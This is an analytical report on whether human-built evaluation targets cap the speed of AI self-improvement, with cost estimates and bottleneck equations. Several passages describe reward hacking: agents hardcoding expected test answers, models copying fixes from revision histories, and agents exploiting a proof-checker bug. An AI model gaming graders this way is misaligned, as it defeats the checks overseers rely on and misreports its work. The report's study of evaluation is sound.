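# Human evaluation design as a limit on the speed of AI-driven takeoff

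## Why AI research needs targets and who makes them

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design better ones still. This process was later called recursive self-improvement, a term that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to writings of 2001 and 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. He meant self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on some task.

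In this report, "recursive self-improvement" means AI systems helping to make better AI systems, which then contribute more. This covers more than a program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a research process spread over AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, whose defining feature is that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Others use the term differently. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies apply it to any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only to a fully autonomous process. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 also ties it to full automation, which this report treats as a separate term.

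In the wide sense, the process is under way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Claude now leads 26% of its model research and development (CityNews, September 2026). This means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Experts disagree about where this will lead. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of a standard method for training models on human feedback, expects much faster capability gains within a year or two. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) sets out his reasons. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea of AIs producing better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He argued in part that a self-improving system would have to test itself exhaustively in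 real-world settings, and testing is the part of the process this report examines.

### One turn of the research cycle

In simplified form, AI research is a loop. Researchers choose a goal and propose a change, perhaps to the training data, the learning algorithm or the software around the model. They test the change in an experiment and score the result. Then they keep or drop the change and start again.

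Suppose a researcher wants to make a coding agent better at repairing software. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands, checking the results and trying again. The researcher proposes training it on records of how experienced programmers track down faults. To test the idea, the researcher trains one small model with those records and another without them, then gives both the same broken programs and counts the repairs. If the first model repairs more, the records go into the next full-sized training run.

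AI systems already do much of the middle of this loop. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, which reports these figures, adds that the agents still struggle with research judgment and experiment planning. People handle both ends of the loop, setting research priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue, as the AI Security Institute notes. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, 2026).

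AI agents' performance varies widely once people have set the goal. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an Anthropic project in which people set the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while AI agents working over 800 cumulative hours came close to solving it. An early result from the research group Epoch AI was less favorable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human-authored paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gains. In late 2026, then, AI had not yet mastered all the steps of research other than setting goals and scoring results. The question of who sets targets is mostly about what happens as AI takes over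 those other steps.

### The parts of an evaluation target

Counting the repairs requires a lot of earlier work. Somebody first has to make evaluation targets, each of which has four parts. To illustrate these parts, suppose a billing library contains a function that adds one month to a date, and the function crashes on 31 January because there is no 31 February.

The *task* is what the agent receives, in this case the bug report and a request to fix it. The *environment* is a copy of the library from before the repair, with everything needed to run it, preferably cut off from the internet so that the agent cannot look up the published repair. The *grader* is the procedure that scores the attempt. Here it is a test suite that adds a month to three awkward dates, compares the results with stored answers, and reruns the library's older tests to see whether the repair broke anything. The *success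 criterion* describes the desired result, which is that adding a month to any date gives a sensible date and whatever worked before still works.

The grader is only a stand-in for the success criterion, so an agent can score well without achieving what the criterion was meant to require. This is called reward hacking. For example, an agent can pass every test by writing the three expected answers straight into the code, without repairing the bug. A grader can also reject an honest repair. The repair might return 1 March where the stored answer is 28 February, and fail, even though the bug report didn't specify which date the customer should see. In that case the criterion itself is incomplete, and somebody who knows the business has to decide when the bill is due, because better tests can't settle that.

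Evaluation design consists of choosing the fault, building the environment, writing the tests, trying to cheat them, and replacing the target when it stops being useful. It matters beyond coding. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. It defines an evaluator as any mechanism that turns a candidate piece of work into a signal of quality, such as a formal proof checker, a test suite or a human rater. Its definition of self-improvement includes an evaluator because "better" has no meaning without one. The paper's summary of the field is that "one bottleneck recurs everywhere: the evaluator".

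### Three uses, and why targets wear out

Researchers put a target like the billing fault to work in three ways, and each makes its own demands.

When a target is used as a training signal, the agent attempts the same task many times, and the learning algorithm reinforces the behaviour that led to passing attempts. This requires many targets of the right difficulty. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the variance of a pass-or-fail score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, about 0.01 when it succeeds 99% of the time, and zero when it always or never does. A method that learns from the contrast between good and bad attempts at the same task therefore learns almost nothing from a task the agent has mastered, and nothing from one far beyond its ability.

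Targets also let researchers choose between experiments. Suppose the model trained on the programmers' records repairs 64% of a batch of 200 faults and the other model repairs 61%. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so a gap of three points could easily be luck. It would take roughly 2,100 faults to make that gap twice its standard error, though usually fewer if both models are run on the same faults. A laboratory that tests many small changes therefore needs a large stock of targets to tell which changes helped.

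The remaining use of targets is to measure a finished model, so that its developer can decide whether to release it and outsiders can compare it with others. For this use, keeping targets secret matters more than having many of them. A model that was trained on the billing fault may have memorized the repair, in which case its success is weak evidence that it can repair the next fault.

These demands conflict. A task that has been used for training is no longer a reliable measure. If researchers consult a task every week to choose between experiments, they gradually start optimising for it, even if it never enters training. Even a secret target loses its value through saturation, when systems score so high that it no longer separates better from worse. Because targets lose value with both use and progress, a laboratory that moves twice as fast can expect to need replacements about twice as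 often. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that benchmarks saturate more and more rapidly, and say that making new ones fast enough is already a problem.

### Does the making of targets set the pace?

If AI speeds up every part of the research cycle except making targets, does the speed of making targets determine how fast the whole cycle can go?

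One view is that people's supply of sound targets caps the speed of a takeoff. By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't accelerated limits the speed-up of the whole. This cap holds only if target-making stays slow, and there are two arguments that it will. The first is that a success criterion records what people want, and somebody has to decide that. The second concerns whether the evaluation signal can be trusted. Chen and colleagues rank evaluation signals from formal verifiers, the strongest, down to a model's unaided assessment of its own work, and report that the self-improvement demonstrated so far follows this ranking. Training on self-generated material works in code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and degrades where no program can. Systems that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judges. Adding AI researchers, even a million of them, would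 not provide a trustworthy signal where one is missing.

The contrary answer is that AI-written targets remove the cap. Evaluation design is cognitive work, and there is no obvious reason it can't be automated as other cognitive work is. MIT Technology Review's *AI is learning how to create itself* (2021) described an early example, Uber's POET software, which generated obstacle courses for simulated walking figures, assessed how they did and assigned the next challenge, all without human involvement. A person may need to state a criterion only once, after which AI systems could write ten thousand tasks and graders for it. Human hours per target would then fall towards zero even if the hours per criterion stayed the same. Tasks that still require people also become bottlenecks, which, as Genewein and colleagues remark, increases the economic pressure to automate them.

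POET also shows where the two answers diverge. The software wrote the courses, but people had built the simulated landscape of fences and ravines and decided that crossing it was worth learning. Chen and colleagues similarly divide the job that keeps people involved, setting research direction, into two parts. One is verification, which better evaluators can take over. The other is the earlier choice of what deserves evaluation, which their ranking of signals doesn't cover. Those who think this choice is small and rare will expect the cap to disappear once AI can write sound graders, while those who think it recurs with every new kind of ability will expect the cap to remain.

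### The "Evaluation Problem"

*From AGI to ASI* (June 2026, since revised) calls this difficulty the "Evaluation Problem": how to design feedback that scales rapidly, gives a dense quantitative signal for *general* intelligence, and still works beyond human ability. Without such feedback, improvement processes "may stall or degenerate". The report examines how AI might develop from roughly human-level general intelligence to systems more capable than large human organisations, and it lists the problem as one of seven possible bottlenecks, alongside data shortages and the growing difficulty of research. Genewein and colleagues also count it among the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

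According to the same table, AI could ease this bottleneck by automating the creation and scaling of evaluations, for instance through loops in which one system sets problems for another to solve, and by helping people give feedback faster. The paper adds that this leaves generality, safety and alignment unsolved. It doesn't estimate how much the bottleneck matters, which depends on how well these methods work and how that changes as AI grows more capable. It classes this as an open research question.

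One case they relate, from a study by Paglieri and colleagues, supports both answers. A group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the automated proof checker that let it rewrite a problem into a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Proof checkers are the strongest class of grader, yet this one failed under pressure in a way its builders had not foreseen. But several agents also pointed out the cheating to their peers, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the agents could have contained the cheating if they had had the power to sanction others, which would make AI systems part of the remedy for bad graders. The experiment covered a single simulated conference and did not test this conjecture.

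### Cap, delay and halt

Arguments about bottlenecks often confuse three different things. A *cap* limits progress to a maximum rate, however much AI labour goes into the other steps. A *delay* pauses progress, for example until a new kind of grader is available, and progress then resumes its former course. A *halt* stops progress permanently, because no usable target exists beyond some level of ability.

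The invented figures below show how easily a cap, a delay and a halt can be mistaken for one another. The figures give the steps of progress per year in a takeoff whose speed would double annually if nothing held it back. The cap is two steps a year, and the delay and the halt both begin in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total after 4 years | Total after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
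| No limit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Cap | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| One-year delay | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Halt | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In year 3, an observer cannot tell a delayed takeoff from a halted one. After four years, the delayed and capped takeoffs have completed the same number of steps, and a year later the delayed one is far ahead. A cap can also rise without disappearing. If targets were the limit and AI assistance lets the same people produce twice as many sound ones, the cap rises from two steps a year to four.

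If every round of research has to wait three months for new targets, there can be at most four rounds a year. This recurring delay limits the speed of progress only if the gain per round is also limited. Four rounds that each improve a system by 10% compound to a 46% improvement, while four rounds of 30% nearly triple its performance. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the entire research and development system, with separate variables for the gain that better AI feeds back into research, the delay before that gain arrives, and the rising difficulty of further improvement. Evaluation can affect more than one of these variables. Slow grading lengthens the delay, and work that fails evaluation reduces the gain because it never reaches the successor system, however autonomous the agents that produced it.

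*From AGI to ASI* uses wording that could describe a halt, a cap or a delay. It says recursive self-improvement might "stall" or "fizzle out" without good enough evaluation, which sounds like a halt. But it also says a possible "evaluation crisis" would "slow down" progress, which could mean a cap or a delay. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that, for every bottleneck they list, it is hard to tell whether it would cause a plateau lasting several years or more, or a friction that slows progress without halting it.

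## Measuring how much human work evaluation design takes

To model evaluation as a bottleneck, a modeller needs to estimate the human evaluation share, which is the fraction of research effort, or of unavoidable research time, that human evaluation design accounts for before AI speeds up the rest. If people spend *E* hours on evaluation design and *R* hours on all other research, the share is *E*/(*E* + *R*). The share can also be calculated in dollars or calendar days, and the result depends heavily on which measure is used.

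The large AI laboratories don't publish *E*, so a modeller has to estimate it one step of the work at a time from scattered prices, reviewer counts and dates.

### Choosing, writing and building

The work begins with choosing what to measure. Almost no one has published how much work this takes, but it affects results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time of that horizon since 2023 fell by a fifth, from 165 days to 131, largely because the tasks had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

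For the next step, writing tasks, the best evidence comes from the market for reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workplaces in which laboratories train agents by trial and error. For a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain drew on conversations with and written answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, newer laboratories and leading ones. Several said a task costs between $200 and $2,000. An especially complex software task can cost $20,000, but rarely does. Barber and Denain give no hours to go with these prices, but at an assumed $100 per hour of work, including management and the seller's margin, the usual range corresponds to 2 to 20 hours per task.

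Evaluations in research mathematics take longer to design. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the several hundred problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a specialist needs several hours to solve a typical problem and several days for the hardest. To finish Tier 4, the most difficult part, Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day meeting in 2025 and expected each to arrive with a prepared problem. Assuming 40 people came and worked eight hours a day, the meeting alone took 640 person-hours, or about 13 for each of the original 50 Tier 4 problems.

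Environments cost more than tasks, but many tasks can share one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, estimates that a replica of a website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of them, which it can reuse for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. If 300 tasks shared that copy, it would cost $1,000 per task. Cheap replicas can waste money. One laboratory researcher complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", letting an AI write it with little checking, and that many such environments are useless for training.

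### Graders, reference solutions and human times

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment. For example, a model may search for a published solution or read later versions of the code that already contain the fix. One founder said that checking for such tricks takes "many many iterations".

Builders also have to make sure that a task can be solved. If the model fails every time, the task may be impossible, which builders can check by having a second person try to solve it without seeing the answer. For training tasks, several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One person suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

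Timing human experts is unnecessary for training, but METR's measurements depend on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people attempt the tasks under roughly the same conditions as the AI agents, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. This is most common for long tasks, which matter most for strong models. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that take a person eight hours or more, compared with six of 14 in the previous suite.

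*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises a METR study that used 170 tasks. In a reply, a co-author of the study says METR had spent over $150,000 on timing people, and more on task bounties and infrastructure. The timing alone comes to almost $900 per task, including tasks that nobody timed successfully. He adds that he would have liked 170 good private tasks, but "there was simply not enough time to construct them".

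The organisation mostly stopped attempts after eight hours, and nobody finished the critic's own task under timed conditions. The task's official length therefore rested mainly on hours reported by a tester whom the critic had recruited, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. The critic vouches for the tester's honesty, and found that leaving out all estimated tasks barely changed the overall trend. One likely explanation is that models of the time failed most of the estimated tasks anyway, so errors in the tasks' lengths had little effect. Such errors matter more as models begin to succeed at long tasks. By February 2026, METR described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated" and said it needed even longer tasks.

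### Faults in finished targets

Human-built targets contain many faults, even after experts have checked them. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding agents, began as 1,699 problems from bug reports in open-source software. Three experts reviewed each problem, for a total of 5,097 reviews. OpenAI kept 500 problems, which works out to about ten reviews for each one kept.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so correct repairs failed. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI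 picked problems on which its model often failed, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark, so the overall rate is at least that high.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these, and this process identified 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks are broken, which excludes any faults the filter missed among the other 445. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because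 some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories.

Some faults lower scores and others raise them. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, those models passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark, perhaps because the tests were too lax or the models had seen the answers.

OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the origin of the tasks, because programmers wrote the bug reports and tests for their colleagues, not as exam questions. OpenAI hopes that benchmarks built specifically to test models will be better. FrontierMath gives some reason for doubt, because mathematicians wrote its problems for that purpose, and Epoch AI still found errors in 42% of the 350 problems when it reviewed its own benchmark. It corrected 135 and removed 12 in June 2026. Some of these errors may not have been fatal, but *FrontierMath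 Tiers 1-4* describes an earlier AI-assisted review that flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed most of those flags were valid.

METR's task suite needed upkeep on a similar scale. Between March 2025 and January 2026, METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, a total equal to about a third of its original suite. It usually did so because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or the tasks were easy to reward-hack.

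Estimates of the work in evaluation design should include repairing broken tasks, because a laboratory needs tasks it can use. If it discards 30% of its tasks as broken, each task it keeps takes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times the work of writing one. Fixing tasks may take less work than discarding them, but it still takes expert time. If the faults are left in place, a test that rejects correct solutions can teach a model to avoid them and can make a useful change to the training method look worthless.

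### The market for training environments

Estimates of how much laboratories spend on environments are uncertain. Barber and Denain heard that contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter, and that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. They also cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments over the next year, though actual spending may differ a good deal. The price per task is better supported, because a researcher on the buying side confirmed the range a seller gave.

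Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in high estimates of what good tasks are worth. Its *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* calculates that a laboratory spends $2,400 of computing power on each task over the task's life. It assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models process), a price of $15 per million tokens, and five training runs that reuse the task. If a laboratory's own cost is $5 per million tokens, the result falls to $800. Even then, saving $100 on a task makes little sense if a bad task wastes several hundred dollars of computing.

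Even $1 billion is a small part of a leading laboratory's budget. Barber and Denain compare it with OpenAI's projected research computing budget for 2026, about $19 billion. It would be around 5% of that, though the two figures belong to different companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's own spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The environment budget would be 2.5% of that, but this comparison is also rough, because the spending isn't limited to research and the budget dates from a year earlier.

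Barber and Denain's interviewees point to quality control as the reason laboratories don't buy more environments, even though environments are cheap relative to computing. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. Buyers also have to make sure that contractors aren't passing off a language model's output as their own. Another founder said that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue, so demand exceeded what that company could make.

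### What money can't speed up

Ten times as many writers can produce roughly ten times as many tasks in the same period, if someone can manage them. But other parts of the work have a minimum duration. If a task takes a skilled person a month, timing someone on it takes a month, no matter how many other people attempt it at the same time.

FrontierMath's repair is one of the few cases with published dates. Epoch AI announced on 11 May 2026 that its review was under way, and released the corrected benchmark 32 days later. Discovering that the benchmark needed repair took far longer. According to dates on systems-analysis.ru, an unofficial reference site, the original problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been complete for more than 14 months at the time of the announcement, and those in Tier 4 for more than 10.

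In research-level mathematics, checking can take longer than the test. The First Proof project gives AI models unpublished research problems. Gilbert explains in *First Proof, Second Proof* that professional mathematicians assess the human solutions a few weeks before the test, and the models then get at most 24 hours. The models' answers need checking afterwards, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that one main finding from the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Software only partly removes the wait for checking. In a separate collection of unsolved problems with automatic checkers, a solution enters the headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026).

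Waiting for an evaluation slows research only if the research has to stop in the meantime. A laboratory can write tasks for its next model while the current one is still training. It needs the new model to finish the work, because it has to measure how often that model succeeds to fully calibrate the tasks' difficulty, and observe how it tries to cheat. This later work might take only days. A laboratory can also keep working with targets it hasn't validated. Developers kept working during the 18 months when the industry relied on SWE-bench Verified, although at least a sixth of its problems were faulty and made their measurements less accurate.

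### A worked example

The table is for a hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 researchers that needs 100,000 new training tasks a year. It includes contractors' hours as well as employees'. The audit times are based on three 15-minute reviews in the low case and five one-hour reviews in the high case. The numbers of reviewers come from OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, but the length of each review is an assumption.

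| Per year | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 | Assumed |
| Hours to write one task and its grader | 2 | 20 | Published prices, assumed $100 an hour |
| Hours to audit one task | 0.75 | 5 | Published reviewer numbers, assumed times |
| Share of tasks that are faulty | 16% | 42% | Published audits, assumed to apply here |
| Hours to repair one faulty task | 2 | 20 | Assumed equal to writing time |
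| Hours for all tasks | 307,000 | 3,340,000 | Calculated |
| Hours for 200 environments | 40,000 | 600,000 | Published prices, assumed number and $100 an hour |
| Hours for choosing criteria and timing people | 36,000 | 360,000 | Assumed 20 or 200 people, 1,800 hours each |
| *E*, all evaluation design | 383,000 | 4,300,000 | Calculated |
| *R*, all other human research | 3,600,000 | 3,600,000 | Assumed 2,000 people, 1,800 hours each |
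| **Human evaluation share, *E*/(*E* + *R*)** | **10%** | **54%** | Calculated |

At $100 an hour, the high case would cost $430 million, less than half the budget that Anthropic reportedly discussed. The gap between the cases comes largely from writing time. If writing or repairing a task took two hours in the high case too, the share would fall from 54% to 33%. The number of tasks matters about as much. With 10,000 tasks instead of 100,000, the high case's share would fall to 26%.

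If the same laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research computing and $1 billion on its researchers (both assumed), evaluation design accounts for 0.3% of spending in the low case and 4% in the high case. Because most of the budget goes to computing, an activity can take half of all human working hours and still account for a small share of spending.

The share of calendar time that evaluation design takes depends on how much of it can overlap with other work. Suppose one round of research takes 90 days, not counting evaluation, and all but five days of evaluation design can overlap with other work. The share is then 5/95, or 5%. If research instead has to stop for 32 days, the length of FrontierMath's announced repair, the share is 32/122, or 26%. Nobody has shown that a laboratory's research ever stopped for that long, so the 26% figure illustrates a possibility.

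Whether to use the money share or the time share depends on the model. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when the money share is appropriate. A laboratory that spends its budget efficiently will shift money between inputs until the last dollar spent on each buys the same amount of progress. If it does so, and returns to scale are constant, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the input grows by 1%. If evaluation design's share were 4%, 1% more of it would yield 0.04% more research effort. If the laboratory spends inefficiently, its spending still reflects what it believes each input is worth. The equality holds for small changes around today's mix of inputs, but a takeoff would change the mix enormously, so modelling one calls for the time share and the equations that use it.

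In all three versions, the definition refers to research before AI speeds up the rest, but the available prices and audits come from 2024 to 2026, when AI already did part of that work. Counting only the hours people now spend on other research makes *R* too small and the share too large. A careful modeller would add back the hours AI has already saved, or state the year the share applies to.

Better estimates would require data that laboratories do not publish. Cunningham and colleagues found "minimal existing estimates of data spend by labs", and they ask companies to publish how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI models for research. Even that breakdown would not show the cost of evaluation design, which falls partly under people and partly under data. A modeller would also need the number of tasks a laboratory buys and builds each year, the fraction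 it rejects, the hours its own staff spend on each step, and the number of days on which finished experiments waited for a usable target.

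## Putting evaluation design into the equations

Amdahl's law, from computing, gives the simplest estimate of how much evaluation design can slow a takeoff. Its inputs are *f*, human evaluation's share of unavoidable research time, and *s*, the speed-up of all other work.

Suppose a round of research takes 100 days. People spend ten of those days on evaluation design while all other work waits, so *f* is 0.1. If AI makes the other work ten times as fast, that work takes nine days instead of 90, and the round takes 19. Research as a whole runs about 5.3 times as fast (100/19). If AI makes the other work 100 times as fast, the round takes 10.9 days and the overall speed-up is about 9.2. Even if the other work took no time, the ten days of evaluation design would remain, so the overall speed-up can't exceed ten.

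Dividing each duration by the original 100 days gives the general formula, in which *S* is the speed-up of research as a whole:

*S* = 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

As *s* grows, *S* approaches 1/*f*. The calendar-time shares from the previous section, 5 days in 95 and 32 days in 122, would give ceilings of 19 and 3.8.

Most of the available gain comes early. With *f* at 0.1, raising *s* from 100 to 200 lifts the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.6. By then evaluation design takes up more than 90% of each round, but *f* is still 0.1 because it is evaluation design's share of the time before acceleration. If a modeller used the share measured late in a takeoff as *f*, the formula would give only the remaining speed-up.

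### When other work can make up for scarce evaluation

In Amdahl's law, a laboratory has no way to make up for slow evaluation design by doing more of something else. Economists have a more general formula in which it can, to a degree that the modeller chooses:

*S* = (*f* × *h*^ρ + (1 − *f*) × *s*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *h* is the amount of human evaluation design per year and *s* is the amount of all other research work per year, each relative to its level before acceleration. If people do as much evaluation design as before, *h* is 1. The weight *f* is the percentage by which *S* rises when *h* grows by 1% from its starting level. In a process where each step waits for the previous one to finish, *f* equals the share of time spent on evaluation design.

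The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If evaluation design becomes 1% more expensive relative to other work, a cost-minimising laboratory will cut the ratio of evaluation design to other work by about σ%. The symbol ρ is only shorthand.

Setting σ to 0.5 makes ρ equal to −1. If *h* is also 1, the formula becomes *S* = (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*^−1)^−1, which is Amdahl's law. The formula would require dividing by zero when σ is 1, but as σ gets close to 1, *S* approaches *h*^*f* × *s*^(1 − *f*). If *h* is 1 and σ is below 1, the ceiling on *S* is (1/*f*)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

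The table keeps the human evaluation share at 10% and *h* at 1.

| σ | Speed-up when *s* = 10 | Speed-up when *s* = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 7.2 | 39 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | None |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | None |

The choice of σ can matter more than the measurement of *f*. The worked example in the previous section gave shares of working hours from 10% to 54%. With σ at 0.5 and *s* at 100, raising the share from 10% to 54% lowers the speed-up from 9.2 to 1.8, a factor of five. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1, with the share fixed at 10%, multiplies the speed-up by 29.

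σ is hard to measure before a takeoff is well under way. If AI has only doubled the speed of other work, the formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.7 when σ is 0.25 and 1.9 when σ is 2. Noise in any measurement of research progress could easily hide that difference. σ may also change over time. A laboratory that runs short of targets this month may have few alternatives, but over two years it could reorganise its research to need fewer targets.

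### The weak-link idea in economics

The case for setting σ below 1 comes from economics. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth, including many services, take up more of it. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. The same happens in the example above, where evaluation design grows from a tenth of each round to nine-tenths because everything else has become faster.

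*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applied Baumol's observation to AI. In its model, the economy's output combines many tasks, with σ below 1, and people do the tasks that machines can't yet do. Aghion, Jones and Jones call this a "weak link" production function because the least productive tasks limit total output. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than on what people and machines already do well. They argue that the same limit can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

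Growth can continue in their model. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows steadily, and labour still earns about two-thirds of income even though people do an ever smaller fraction of the tasks. This happens because the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. For evaluation design, this means that Amdahl's ceiling stays fixed only as long as the same evaluation tasks need people.

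*AI and Our Economic Future*, a more recent essay by Charles Jones, one of the three, illustrates weak links with computers. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. This is good evidence that σ is below 1, but weaker evidence of how far below. Suppose calculation once made up 30% of the work in some field and then became 100 million times more abundant, while everything else stayed the same. The formula gives a speed-up of about 250 if σ is 1, but only 2.9 if σ is 0.75 and 1.4 if it is 0.5. A modest historical gain would therefore rule out a σ of 1, but not 0.75 or 0.5. For evaluation design with *s* at 100, the speed-up is 39 if σ is 0.75 but only 9 if it is 0.5.

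There is also evidence that weak links need not matter much. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected the effects of AI on 65 American industries. Baumol's effect on total growth was small if buyers could easily switch between industries' products, or if workers and capital could move freely between industries. The study covers whole industries over a decade, not steps of research, but the freedom to move workers also changes the ceiling a great deal within a laboratory.

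### Benjamin Jones's three determinants

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, built a model of research in which a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines. Three things determine how much AI speeds up progress: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks. The parameter θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks and plays the role of ρ above, so σ = 1/(1 − θ). Jones identifies Amdahl's law with the case θ = −1, where σ is 0.5.

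His examples show that the share of tasks matters more than how well AI performs them. They use θ = −1 and start with machines of all kinds accounting for a third of research spending:

| Change | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the tasks machines now do | 1.44 |
| Machines become infinitely productive at everything they now do | 2.25 |
| Machines also take over 25% of human research tasks, with infinite productivity | 4 |
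| Machines also take over 90% of human research tasks, with infinite productivity | 225 |

The lowest figure applies because much research equipment, such as microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings, doesn't improve when AI does. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of all human research tasks, however good it is at the others.

The last ceiling, 225, is the square of what Amdahl's law would give. After AI takes over 90% of human tasks, people still do work that accounted for 6.7% of the original spending, which implies a ceiling of 15 under Amdahl's law. The ceiling here is higher because the laboratory can move its budget. As machine work becomes almost free, the laboratory spends nearly all its money on people, and so buys 15 times as much of the work that was holding it back.

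Suppose evaluation design takes 10% of the budget, σ is 0.5, and all other work becomes 100 times as productive. With a fixed supply of evaluators, research runs 9.2 times as fast. If the laboratory can shift its spending and wages don't change, it would raise evaluation design's share of the budget to 53%, and research would run 28 times as fast. The maximum speedup, however productive the other work becomes, rises from 10 times to 100 times. Much of the argument over Amdahl's law depends on whether a laboratory could buy more than five times as much sound evaluation design at the same price.

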